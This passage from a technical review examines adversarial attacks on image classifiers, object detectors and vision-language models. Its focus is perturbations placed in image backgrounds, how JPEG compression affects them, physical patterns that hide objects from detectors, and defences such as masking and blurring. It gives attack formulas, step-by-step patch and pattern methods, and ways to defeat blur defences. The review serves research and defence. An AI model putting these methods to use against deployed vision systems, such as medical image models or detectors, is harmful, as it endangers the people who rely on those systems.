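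If the limit is 20, an entry can rise to 21, which turns a texture coefficient of 48 into 42. If the limit is 100, the entry can rise far enough to make the coefficient zero. Across 2,000 ImageNet pictures, untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time at a limit of 20 and always at 100. Targeted attacks succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time at a limit of 20 and almost always at 100.

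The attack's success rate depended heavily on how it approximated rounding. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 5.0 per cent of the time with ordinary rounding, 65.2 per cent with Shin and Song's formula, and 97.2 per cent with a smooth curve that gradually becomes as steep as ordinary rounding.

JPEG compression can weaken added noise, but it can't restore detail that an attack has removed. At quality 30, it restored the correct label for most pictures altered by PGD, which adds noise. For pictures altered by AdvDrop, which removes detail, it restored the correct label in fewer than 30 per cent of cases at any quality. Those pictures may have recovered because compression also removed details that supported the wrong label.

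Duan and colleagues' attack altered the whole picture and tended to remove detail from richly textured areas, including those on the object. A background version could apply the rounding only to blocks outside the object. This might work on grass or gravel, but a plain wall has almost no detail to remove.

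## Are images that are already compressed easier to attack?

Classifiers label fewer attacked images correctly when the images were compressed before the attack, but part of the difference comes from errors caused by compression alone. It is unclear whether compression also makes images that are still labelled correctly after compression easier to attack. The main evidence that it does is *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (April 2026), which has serious weaknesses. All its attacks change the whole image, so it offers no direct evidence about backgrounds.

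In this setting, the attacker starts from a picture that has already gone through compression and decoding, written C(x), and changes its pixels. With FGSM, the altered picture is

x′ = C(x) + ε · sign(∇L(C(x), y))

Shin and Song had to approximate the rounding to compute a gradient through the compression. Here the attacker computes the gradient at C(x), which is already compressed, and so doesn't need the approximation.

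Dziugaite and colleagues point out that virtually every image classification dataset consists of JPEG files. The "uncompressed" pictures in these experiments have therefore usually been compressed once already, and the tests compare them with pictures that have lost more detail.

### The idea of a shrinking region

Every correctly labelled picture is surrounded by similar pictures that get the same label. The 2026 study's hypothesis is that compression lowers the margin and shrinks this region, so a perturbation of a given size moves the picture out of it more often.

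The researchers measured the region by moving each of 100 correctly labelled pictures along the gradient of the loss and in a random direction at right angles to it. This gave a grid of 61 by 61 altered versions per picture. They classified every version without compression and after JPEG compression at qualities from 95 down to 10. As quality fell, the average margin and the share of versions with the right label fell, while the share with a negative margin rose.

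These three pieces of evidence overlap, since the shares with correct labels and with negative margins add up to 100 per cent, apart from ties. The pictures were also chosen because the classifier labelled them correctly before compression, but at quality 10 it may mislabel the picture at the centre of the grid and many of the versions around it.

A more basic problem is that the researchers moved each picture before compressing it, whereas the attack perturbs a picture that is already compressed. The grid therefore doesn't show the surroundings of the attacker's starting picture.

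### Why a smaller margin may not mean an easier attack

The size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends on the gradients as well as the margin. In the earlier example of a background with 75,264 values and an average gradient size of 0.005, moving every value by one intensity level lowers the margin by about 1.48. If the margin is 4.0, the attacker needs 2.7 levels. If compression cuts the margin to 2.5 and leaves the gradients unchanged, 1.7 levels are enough. But if compression also weakens the gradients to 0.003, the attacker needs 2.8 levels, slightly more than without compression, despite the smaller margin.

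The study's theoretical argument uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the margin can change. If the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of Euclidean norm, an image with a margin of 2 is safe from every perturbation with a norm below 0.2. Halving the margin halves this guarantee to 0.1, but the smallest perturbation that causes an error could have a norm of 0.5 in both cases. The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant is a lower limit on the distance to an error, but the researchers treat it as an upper limit.

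JPEG compression as a whole has no Lipschitz constant either, because rounding makes it jump.

### Does the order of attack and compression matter?

The study's most striking result is for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was 79.26 per cent without an attack. It fell to 8.46 per cent when the images were compressed and then attacked with FGSM. When the images were attacked first, accuracy fell to 23.38 per cent, and compressing them afterwards raised it to 45.86 per cent.

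Accuracy differs by 37 points between compressing images before the attack and compressing them afterwards, but 22 of those points come from compression repairing attacked images, an effect earlier research had already shown. Only the drop from 23.38 per cent after plain FGSM to 8.46 per cent with compression first suggests that compressing first helps the attacker. However, the study's main results table gives the accuracy after plain FGSM as 10.03 per cent. Measured against that figure, compressing first lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

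Different budgets might explain why the two baselines differ, but the reported budgets also conflict. The main table lists the pair 10.03 and 8.46 per cent at a budget of 0.03, while a separate test of budgets lists the same pair at 0.06. In that test, plain FGSM at a budget of 0.04 left 22.80 per cent, close to the 23.38 per cent in the order comparison. Compressing first lowered the 22.80 per cent to 19.50 per cent. The researchers write that the gap grows with the budget, but in their FGSM figures for ResNet-18 it shrinks from 3.9 points at 0.02 to 0.7 points at 0.08.

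The two orders in this comparison also differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker who perturbs a compressed image computes the gradient for the exact image that the classifier will receive. When the compression came after the attack, the attacker did not account for it. Shin and Song's results show that this difference matters a great deal.

### Separating the attack from the damage done by compression

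Mistakes that compression alone causes should not be counted as successes of the attack. For ImageNet, the study reports accuracy after compression without an attack, so we can roughly separate the two effects. The last two columns below show the accuracy after FGSM divided by the accuracy just before it.

| Network | Accuracy, no change | JPEG only | FGSM only | JPEG, then FGSM | Correct labels surviving FGSM, no JPEG first | Correct labels surviving FGSM, JPEG first |
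|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.28% | 54.67% | 15.45% | 1.47% | 23% | 3% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.10% | 66.29% | 52.46% | 32.64% | 65% | 49% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.00% | 70.66% | 46.78% | 33.49% | 58% | 47% |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.83% | 68.67% | 48.21% | 33.63% | 61% | 49% |

Compression alone caused a drop of 9 to 14 points. The attack still did more damage to the compressed pictures after correction for this drop, which is the study's best evidence for its hypothesis.

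The same correction could remove the effect on CIFAR-100. Compression alone lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet by 19 per cent of its original value. If it lowered accuracy by the same proportion on CIFAR-100, an equally effective attack would leave about 8.2 per cent of the compressed pictures correctly labelled, close to the reported 8.46 per cent.

The ImageNet result is unconvincing because the attacks seem to have differed in strength. The researchers describe the budgets as identical, but the default settings they list give the attacks on compressed pictures larger budgets and more steps. The PSNR figures also suggest that the perturbations were unequal. For PGD on ResNet-50, they correspond to a typical change of 3.1 levels without compression and 7.6 levels with it. For FGSM, the change is larger without compression, at about 49 levels compared with 7. Some of this may come from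 measuring the two attacks against different reference pictures, but if an FGSM attack really changed values by 49 levels, it would be a strange baseline for one that changed them by 7.

The plain PGD attack also seems to have been weaker than it could have been. It left ResNet-50 with 9.67 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.98 per cent when the images were compressed first. Reddy and Gujral's whole-image PGD, which could run for many rounds, always succeeded. If a baseline attack stops early, the gain from extra steps can be mistaken for an effect of compression.

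Compression didn't consistently make PGD more effective, even within one dataset. On CIFAR-100, compressing images with JPEG first made the attack less effective against the two ResNets in the main table. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.01 to 4.73 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 0.12 to 8.91 per cent for ResNet-50. For the large transformer ViT-L/16, it fell from 14.47 to 3.67 per cent.

### Results on adversarially trained classifiers

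The researchers also attacked six adversarially trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with a budget of 8 levels. Compressing the pictures first lowered accuracy under FGSM by 6.8 to 8.8 points and under PGD by 4.5 to 8.2 points. For example, DMAT, a network whose training included generated pictures, fell from 41.24 to 36.74 per cent accuracy under PGD.

These results are more consistent than those for ordinary networks, but they don't include accuracy after compression alone. Under PGD, accuracy was 11 to 21 per cent lower in relative terms when the images had been compressed. On ImageNet, compression without any attack lowered accuracy by 12 to 19 per cent. Errors from compression alone could therefore explain most or all of the difference, unless compression affects adversarially trained networks much less.

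A stronger attack would make the comparison more reliable. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of hardened classifiers, uses AutoAttack, a combination of white-box and black-box attacks, because error-prone tests often make classifiers look more robust than they are. The 2026 study reports AutoAttack results for the six classifiers only on uncompressed pictures. DMAT's accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (42.66 per cent) than under the study's own PGD, which suggests that the two attacks' settings were not fully matched.

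### Independent evidence on degraded pictures

Theory does support a link between errors on degraded pictures and closeness to an error, at least for random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from a linear classifier that makes errors at a rate μ when a picture receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is then

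d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a share μ of a standard normal distribution lies. With an error rate of 1 per cent and σ at 0.1, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

For any classifier with an error rate below one half, the same expression is an upper limit on the median distance from the *noisy* pictures to their nearest error. If the error rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent at the same noise level, the limit falls from 0.23 to 0.13. Ford and colleagues estimated the distances for five networks and found them close to the limit.

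The amplifier hypothesis needs this type of upper limit, but this one doesn't carry over to JPEG. The proof relies on the geometry of Gaussian noise, while compression produces a single altered version of each picture. The result makes it plausible that badly degraded pictures lie closer to errors, but it doesn't show how much closer JPEG brings them.

In one experiment, a different form of compression did not make images easier to attack. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) shrank 2,000 ImageNet pictures and enlarged them again before AlexNet classified them. Shrinking them from 227 to 100 pixels across lowered accuracy from 57.75 to 48.10 per cent. Perturbations computed without the resizing fooled the network every time when the pictures were not resized, but only 41.65 per cent of the time when they were. Making the perturbations ten times as large raised this to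 88.30 per cent. The researchers concluded that the network was as vulnerable to a direct attack with resizing as without it.

One likely reason is that compression preserves the frequencies to which networks are most sensitive. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the label using only certain DCT frequencies. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this perturbation was much smaller at low frequencies than at high ones. JPEG mostly preserves the low frequencies, so an attacker can still use them after compression. On CIFAR-10 the required sizes were more even across frequencies, which suggests that networks also use fine detail there. Compression may therefore destroy more useful information in such small pictures, and results from CIFAR may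 exaggerate its effect on ordinary photographs.

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combined ordinary perturbations with changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Applying these in the best order instead of a random one raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 7 per cent on ImageNet. But the attacker also chose the strength of every change to do as much harm as possible, whereas JPEG compression is not designed to do harm. *OODRobustBench* (2023), a test of 706 hardened classifiers, found that they are less robust when pictures differ from the training data; heavy compression is one such difference.

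By contrast, *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that compression models with realistic-looking output made attacks considerably harder. Its attacks had to pass through the compression, so this result is about compression as a defence and doesn't contradict the 2026 study.

### Saving the altered picture as a JPEG again

An attacker who perturbs a compressed image may have to upload it to a website that compresses it again. If the second compression uses the same quantization table and the same blocks, it removes small changes more reliably than the first would have if they had been made before it.

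After the first compression, every DCT coefficient is a whole multiple k of its table entry Q. If the attack adds p to it, the second compression gives

Q · round((kQ + p) / Q) = kQ, whenever |p| < Q/2

The change disappears, whatever the value of k. In the earlier example of a textured block, the checkerboard added 13.1 to a coefficient and pushed it over a rounding boundary. If the picture has already been compressed with the same table, that coefficient starts at zero and 13.1 rounds back to zero, so texture no longer helps the perturbation survive.

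Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Distillation*, used this property in a defence that rounds pictures once at the camera and again before classification. They showed that changing each pixel by at most ε levels shifts a coefficient by less than 8ε, so a table entry above 16ε always removes the change. If pixels can change by up to 2 levels, the entry must exceed 32, as 43 of the 64 entries in the standard brightness table do at quality 50. The decoder also rounds pixels to whole levels, which adds a small error, but this rarely matters with entries this large.

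The attacker can still use the low frequencies that remain after JPEG compression. But according to Fardin and colleagues, attacks that ignore JPEG tend to put their changes into the high frequencies that JPEG destroys.

A second compression at a different quality can have the opposite effect and amplify a small change. At quality 75 the entry for the highest frequency is 50, so a coefficient may have that value. Saving the picture again at quality 50, where the entry is 99, rounds 50 up to 99. If the attacker lowers the coefficient by 1, to 49, it rounds down to zero instead, so a change of 1 becomes a difference of 99. Cropping or resizing the picture between the two compressions also breaks the pattern, because the new blocks no longer match the old ones.

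An attacker who controls the last save can choose how to round the pixel values, as in Sielmann's attack. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022), in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, note that many attacks produce fractional pixel values and stop working once a program rounds them to make an image file. Their method looks for a rounding that stays close to the intended values but still makes the classifier mislabel the image. It also works for JPEG files, but it can't control how a website will compress the file later.

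### An experiment on the background alone

No published study appears to have attacked only the backgrounds of compressed pictures and then tested whether people notice. Such an experiment would need to separate the effects of compression, location and visibility, which could work as follows:

1. **Prepare the pictures.** Start with losslessly stored photographs and outline each object once, on the uncompressed version. Make copies at qualities 95, 75, 50 and 25, decode them and save the pixels without further loss.
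2. **Measure compression alone.** Record the label and margin of every copy before the attack. Base the main comparison on photographs that the classifier labels correctly at every quality, and report the others separately.
3. **Attack matched regions.** Run masked PGD on the background, the object and the whole picture, with the same budgets, step sizes, numbers of rounds and random starts. Add a version in which the object and background masks have equal areas.
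4. **Find the smallest budget that works.** Repeat each attack with different budgets, because a success rate at one budget can hide a change in distance.
5. **Compress again.** Save the altered pictures at the same quality and at others, using perturbations that ignore this step and perturbations that allow for it.

The lossless storage in the first step matters because saving a test picture as a JPEG can affect the result. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore reports separate results for corrupted pictures kept in memory and those saved to disk.

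Using the same photographs throughout matters just as much. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) repeatedly drew 1,000 pictures at random from a pool of 19,025. In one comparison, the share of PGD attacks that transferred to another network ranged from 61.7 to 74.0 per cent, depending only on which pictures were drawn.

Testing the same photographs with and without compression also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose that, among 1,000 photographs, compression makes the attack succeed on 60 where it had failed and fail on 30 where it had succeeded. The success rate rises by 3 percentage points, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500 experiments. If the compressed and uncompressed images came from two separate sets of 1,000 photographs, with success rates near 50 per cent, a difference of at least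 3 points would occur by chance almost one time in five.

To test whether compression helps background attacks more than object attacks, the researchers would compare its effect on their success rates. If success rose from 60 to 70 per cent in the background and from 65 to 69 per cent on the object, the extra effect on the background would be 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points. The perturbation budget should keep both rates well below 100 per cent so that they have room to rise.

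Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues consider PGD unsuitable for measuring the distance to an error because it works within a fixed limit. They instead used DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear at each step and moves towards the nearest wrong label. A masked version of DeepFool could measure that distance separately for the background and the object.

Human viewers should compare the altered picture with its compressed but unperturbed copy. If they saw the uncompressed original instead, they might notice the compression rather than the attack. Some pairs should be identical, to measure false alarms, and some viewers should see single pictures without any warning. The same noise should appear on the object in some pictures and in the background in others.

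Compression could make a perturbation in the background either easier or harder to see. On a plain wall, it removes camera grain that might have hidden the perturbation. At low quality, however, the visible edges of the JPEG blocks might hide it.

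## Do background attacks work on object detectors and in the physical world?

Background attacks work on object detectors. In digital images, faint changes outside the objects have cut detectors' accuracy by about two fifths, but only when the attacker could compute the detector's gradients. Physical background attacks have used large, plainly visible patterns, so they are evidence that detectors depend on backgrounds but not that an attacker can hide the change.

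### How a detector differs from a classifier

A detector returns a list of objects, each with a box, a label and a confidence, rather than one label for the whole picture. Single-stage detectors, such as the widely used YOLO, produce this list in one pass. YOLO divides the picture into a grid, and each cell predicts several boxes. For each box, the network estimates the probability that the box contains any object (the objectness) and the probability of each class given that it does. The confidence is the objectness multiplied by the probability of the labelled class.

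Suppose the objectness of a box around a dog is 0.8 and the probability of "dog" is 0.9, which gives a confidence of 0.72. If a change to the background lowers the objectness to 0.25, the confidence falls to 0.225. A program that ignores boxes with confidence below 0.25 no longer reports the dog. Raising the scores of a box on an empty wall far enough makes the program report an object that isn't there.

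Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first run a region proposal network, which picks out boxes likely to contain an object. A second network then labels the best proposals and adjusts their edges. It cannot detect an object that no proposal covers.

In both designs, as in classifiers, the receptive fields of the later layers extend far beyond the object, so pixels outside a box can affect its scores and position. Position matters because a detection usually counts as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlap in at least half of the total area they cover. If a predicted box of 100 × 100 pixels matches the true box exactly, shifting it sideways by 40 pixels lowers this ratio to 0.43, and the detection becomes an error.

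Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which falls when the detector misses objects or ranks false ones above real ones. Suppose the test pictures contain four cats and the detector finds them all without errors. An attack that hides two of them from the detector lowers the average precision for cats from 100 to 50 per cent. An attack that makes it report four false cats with higher confidence than the real ones also lowers the average precision to 50 per cent, although the detector still finds every real cat.

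Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, separated these effects by ignoring false detections in the area they altered. They put a visible square in the top-left corner of each picture, covering less than 6 per cent of it, and used only pictures in which the square did not overlap the target objects. The mAP of YOLOv2 fell from 76.0 to 55.4 per cent, while white squares and random noise had no effect. The drop ranged widely between classes, from 5 points for dining tables to 35 for trains.

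They also changed the later layers of YOLOv2 so that each position drew on a smaller area of the image. This network was less accurate than the original, at 59.6 per cent, but a corner square computed for each class did not lower its accuracy. YOLOv2's wide receptive field therefore very likely lets a distant square affect the detection of an object.

### Faint patches around the objects

Li, Bian and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, used much fainter changes. Their white-box attack chooses the patches as well as the pixel values:

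1. Group objects that are close together, because one patch can affect several of them.
2. Place three small patches near each group where the gradients are strongest, keeping a minimum distance from the objects.
3. Change the pixels in the patches along the gradient. Each step has a Euclidean norm of 30 levels, or about 0.17 levels per value if the patches contain 30,000 values.
4. Extend each patch in the direction that adds the most gradient, and repeat.

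The attack stops after 250 rounds, when no correct detections remain, or when the PSNR falls below a limit (35 decibels for two-stage detectors and 30 for single-stage ones). If the PSNR covers only the pixels in the patches, these limits correspond to typical changes of 4.5 and 8.1 levels. Li and colleagues call the patches imperceptible but report no test with viewers. In the studies described earlier, many people began to notice changes between 4 and 8 levels.

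The loss has three parts. The first raises the score of the strongest wrong class for each correctly detected object, the second moves the object's box out of place, and the third creates false objects in the background. Li and colleagues tested each part on 2,000 images from MS COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. The table gives the mAP averaged over five two-stage and eight single-stage detectors.

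| Change to the patches | Two-stage detectors | Single-stage detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| Random noise of the same size | 61.7% | 48.8% |
| Wrong classes for real objects | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| Displaced boxes | 43.5% | 34.4% |
| False objects | 49.8% | 30.7% |
| All three parts | 36.3% | 27.8% |

The paper does not count correct and false detections separately, so these figures only suggest how much each kind of error contributes. Creating false objects was the most effective single method against single-stage detectors and the least effective against two-stage ones, probably because the second network rejects many false proposals. Because the false objects overlap the altered patches by design, they are weaker evidence of the background's influence than errors on real objects, whose pixels the attack does not change.

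Li and colleagues also tried to make single-stage detectors detect people who were not there. The average mAP fell only from 49.1 to 45.1 per cent, which they took as a sign that this is harder. But mAP is a poor measure of such an attack, because "person" is only one of 80 equally weighted classes. False detections of people can directly lower the mAP by at most 1.25 points, so most of the 4-point drop must have come from other classes.

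The patches rarely transferred to other detectors. Patches computed for a Faster R-CNN built on VGG-16 lowered that detector's mAP from 62.4 to 41.9 per cent, but lowered the mAP of a ResNet-50 version only from 64.7 to 61.6 per cent. Transfer between two-stage and single-stage detectors was even weaker.

### What happens to a pattern in front of a camera

In the physical world, an attacker has to put the pattern on paper, a wall or a screen because they cannot make small changes to chosen pixels directly. The camera then records the pattern from an angle and distance that the attacker may not control.

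Distance removes fine detail. A camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a width of about 1.2 metres at 1 metre away and 10.4 metres at 9 metres away. If the detector shrinks the picture to 416 pixels across, as Saha and colleagues' YOLOv2 did, each pixel covers 2.8 millimetres at 1 metre and 25 millimetres at 9 metres. A checkerboard of 5-millimetre squares is still distinct at 1 metre, but at 9 metres each pixel averages about 25 squares into an almost even grey.

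Printing, glare and uneven light can also reduce contrast. If contrast halves, a pattern spanning 200 brightness levels still spans 100, but a difference of 2 levels shrinks to 1, which sensor noise can easily exceed. Compression in the camera then removes more fine detail. A slight camera movement also shifts a faint perturbation, so many of its positive and negative changes land on the wrong pixels.

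Even visible patches lose strength in the physical world. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches computed digitally and then applied to a real scene lowered YOLOv3's average confidence in five objects only from 0.96 to 0.88, and nearly all of the drop came from a cup. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the detector's average precision against a printed patch recovered from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance increased to 9 metres. The patch also worked less well in brighter light. These experiments did not isolate the effect of the background, but a faint background pattern would face the same losses and start with less contrast.

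Attackers compensate by simulating such conditions while they compute the pattern, as *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does for patches placed on objects. They also use larger patterns. In aerial object detection, *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) reports that background patterns work better when they are bigger and closer to the target. *CBA* (2023) describes patterns that surround the target and leave it untouched, and tests them on scaled-down scenes.

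### One visible pattern for every picture

*Attack Anything* extends this approach to everyday objects. It computes a single pattern P from many training pictures and uses it to replace the whole background of new ones:

x′ = M_obj ⊙ x + M_bg ⊙ P

The masks M_obj and M_bg select the objects and the background. The pattern may use the full range of pixel values. The attack minimises the detector's objectness scores and the size of its boxes, plus a smoothness term that adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

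smoothness = Σ (p(i+1, j) − p(i, j))² + (p(i, j+1) − p(i, j))²

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a black-and-white checkerboard adds 1 to this sum for every pair of neighbours, while a gradual slope from black to white over 100 steps adds 0.0001 per pair. The term therefore favours broad shapes, which a camera can record. The final version gives more weight to places where separately computed parts of the pattern meet.

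The researchers tested 19 detectors digitally, by replacing the backgrounds of COCO pictures, and physically, by filming a bottle of cola in front of an LED screen that showed the pattern. The table gives the results for five of the detectors, each attacked with a pattern computed for it. The detection rate is the share of video frames in which the detector found the bottle.

| Detector | Digital mAP: original | Random noise | Pattern | Detection rate: original | Random noise | Pattern |
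|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 68.9% | 59.3% | 26.1% | 100% | 85.3% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | 66.1% | 57.4% | 36.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 4.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0% | 47.4% | 38.5% | 100% | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 58.7% | 48.7% | 39.6% | 100% | 80.0% | 24.0% |
| Swin Transformer | 68.1% | 59.4% | 56.7% | 100% | 99.3% | 4.3% |

Random noise alone accounts for about three quarters of the digital drop for Swin Transformer, but less than a quarter for YOLOv5x.

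The physical test used a different measure from the digital one and was easier, which may explain why its results look stronger. It used a single bottle directly in front of a bright screen, which avoids the losses of printing. In the digital test, many of the COCO pictures are crowded, and the objects still detected after the attack were mostly surrounded by other objects, such as people inside a bus. The attack does not alter those surrounding objects either.

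Smooth background patterns worked much better in physical tests. In a comparison in *Attack Anything*, the detector still found the object in 57.3 per cent of frames when the pattern was not smooth, and in none when it was.

Patterns transferred unevenly between detectors. With a pattern computed for the detector TOOD, all 19 detectors found the bottle in at most 20.1 per cent of frames. With one computed for SSD, Faster R-CNN found it in 98.9 per cent, far more often than in front of random noise. Using two detectors to compute the pattern hid the bottle better. RetinaNet found it in 58.5 per cent of frames with a pattern from YOLOv5m, 12.9 per cent with one from Mask R-CNN, and 2.6 per cent with one that was half from each.

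Results were weaker in a 3D simulation. The background pattern hid a car from YOLOv3 in all 360 views, but YOLOv5x and Swin Transformer still detected it in every view at the same confidence threshold.

*Blind object detectors via transferable background adversarial attack* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2027) appears to be the journal version of this work. It claims that the attack generalises across objects and models, whereas *Attack Anything* had also claimed that it generalises across tasks.

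### Models that describe pictures

The closest recent test of a faint background attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, is by Ghosh and colleagues, who used medical scans. They had a language model score the answers, with high scores for plausible but wrong diagnoses. The table shows how the score varied with the budget.

| Budget, in levels | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
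|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The damage at 4 levels is unclear because these scores are not success rates and the comparison has no score for unaltered scans. The increase in scores with the budget is better evidence that the altered background pixels affected the answers. Removing the term that draws the model's attention to those pixels lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.55 for Qwen and from 0.46 to 0.27 for Gemini.

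The results still don't fully isolate the effect of the background, because the attack optimises both image and text. Optimising only the image gave scores of 0.47 for Qwen and 0.26 for Gemini, lower than optimising only the text (0.62 and 0.37). The comparison also didn't include the same perturbation on the diagnostic region, which would show whether the background is a good place to attack.

*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) compares changes to the object with changes to the background, but uses ordinary edits instead of optimised ones. It used pictures in which one object contradicts what a model would expect, and measured how strongly the model favoured what the picture showed over its expectation. In ten of eleven models, blurring, greying or adding noise to the object weakened this preference more than doing the same to the rest of the picture. When the whole picture was badly blurred,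 restoring only the object raised the share of answers that matched the picture by 10 to 35 percentage points in the nine models tested. Restoring an equal area elsewhere made little difference. These pictures were chosen because a single object determines the answer, so the background may matter more in ordinary pictures.

Background can also distract a model from a clearly visible object. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that vision-language models recognised objects better when the background was removed, and best when it was only blurred. But keeping the background helped when a silhouette covered the object.

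The background can even affect whether a system answers at all. Sahoo and colleagues let three CLIP-type models decline to label a bird when the margin was small, using a threshold meant to accept 80 per cent of the pictures. The models answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often for the worst-served combination of bird and background than for all pictures. Differences between the birds may explain part of this gap, but the models' margins also shifted when only the background changed.

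## Which defences help against background attacks?

Adversarial training is the best-supported defence, because it keeps some of its effect when an attacker optimises directly against the trained classifier. Removing the background would stop a background attack completely if the defender always knew where the object was, but an attacker can try to mislead the program that finds the object. Blurring, compression and detection have mostly been tested against attackers who ignored them, and blurring and compression work much less well when the attacker takes them into account.

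### Attacking the defence along with the classifier

A serious test assumes that the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. If a program g processes every picture before the classifier f labels it, this attacker solves

maximise L(f(g(x + M ⊙ d)), y)

instead of attacking f alone.

Carlini and Wagner showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that a defence can fail once the attack accounts for it. They put a simple blur in front of a classifier, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. When the attack ignored the blur and only just changed the label, the blur restored the right label for 80 per cent of the altered pictures. Without accounting for the blur, an attack needed a perturbation three times as large to survive it. But when they attacked the blur and the classifier as a single network, the average perturbation was no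 larger than without the blur.

### Removing the background

Suppose the defender knows the attacker's mask and turns the background black. The classifier then receives

(1 − M) ⊙ (x + M ⊙ d) = (1 − M) ⊙ x

Removing an image's background also removes any perturbation confined to it, however large. A classifier trained on images without backgrounds would be equally accurate with or without a background attack.

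Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, measured robustness when the attacker can still change the object. They trained VGG-19 networks on objects cropped from COCO photographs and on German traffic signs, with and without backgrounds. They then attacked the networks using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8 levels. For networks given no background, the attack could change only the object's pixels.

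| Training | Background | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Kept | 79.5% | 2.3% | 98.0% | 18.7% |
| Ordinary | Removed | 81.6% | 3.0% | 98.0% | 38.4% |
| Adversarial | Kept | 61.5% | 30.8% | 89.5% | 55.3% |
| Adversarial | Removed | 72.9% | 53.6% | 91.2% | 64.6% |

If the masks were correct, removing the background would keep the ordinary COCO network's accuracy at 81.6 per cent under any attack confined to the background. When the attacker could also change the object, its accuracy was 3.0 per cent. Removing the background gave this network almost no protection against changes to the object, but it helped the adversarially trained COCO network a great deal. On the traffic signs, it helped both networks, and the ordinary one gained more.

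Some of the gain in the table may come from giving the attacker fewer pixels. Vaishnavi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that robustness is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of input values. The masks for the traffic signs kept only about a quarter of each picture, so by this rule the network would become about twice as robust whatever the removed pixels showed. A comparison with randomly removed pixels would separate the effect of having fewer pixels from the effect of removing the background.

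Two later papers also report gains from removing background perturbations. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) used FGSM on digits and pictures of clothing, and found almost perfect robustness on the digits when the network also used their edges. In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), exact outlines of the object gave more robustness than boxes around it, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. Both papers call their results an upper bound because they assume the defender can reliably find the object.

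The COCO results probably understate how much losing context lowers accuracy. The pictures were cropped around the object and other objects were blacked out, so there was little of the scene left to remove. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, masking the backgrounds of ordinary ImageNet photographs lowered average accuracy from 97.7 to 84.4 per cent, although those networks had not trained on masked pictures.

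The more serious objection is that the defender has to compute the mask from the altered picture, and Tong and colleagues point out that segmentation networks can themselves be attacked. A background perturbation could make the network treat part of the background as object, which would let that part of the perturbation reach the classifier. It could also make the network treat part of the object as background, so that the defence erases what the classifier needs. Vaishnavi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and hope that statistical tests will reveal such attacks, but they used fixed masks and did not try an attack on segmentation.

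### Blurring the background

A softer version of this defence keeps the background's colours and broad shapes but removes its fine detail. Brama and Grinshpoun (2020), in *Heat and Blur*, do this in four steps:

1. Classify the picture and trace the result back through the network, to estimate how much each pixel contributed.
2. Keep the roughly 5 per cent of pixels with the highest values, which mostly lie on the outlines of the main object.
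3. Blur the whole picture, then restore the original values of those pixels.
4. Classify the result.

The method depends on the outlines still belonging to the true object when the label is wrong. Brama and Grinshpoun found that this held even in pictures from targeted attacks. In one example, the method restored the correct label to a dog that VGG-19 had mistaken for an Egyptian cat. They describe the loss of accuracy on clean pictures as moderate.

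Blurring works best on fine noise. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel removes almost all of a single-pixel checkerboard, but a wave that repeats every 8 pixels keeps about 73 per cent of its strength. An attacker who knows about the blur can therefore use coarser patterns. They can also try to move the high values onto the background, so that the defence restores the perturbation. Brama and Grinshpoun tested Carlini–Wagner and other attacks computed for VGG-19 without the defence. They concede that attackers who took similar defences into account have easily broken them.

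### Training on altered backgrounds

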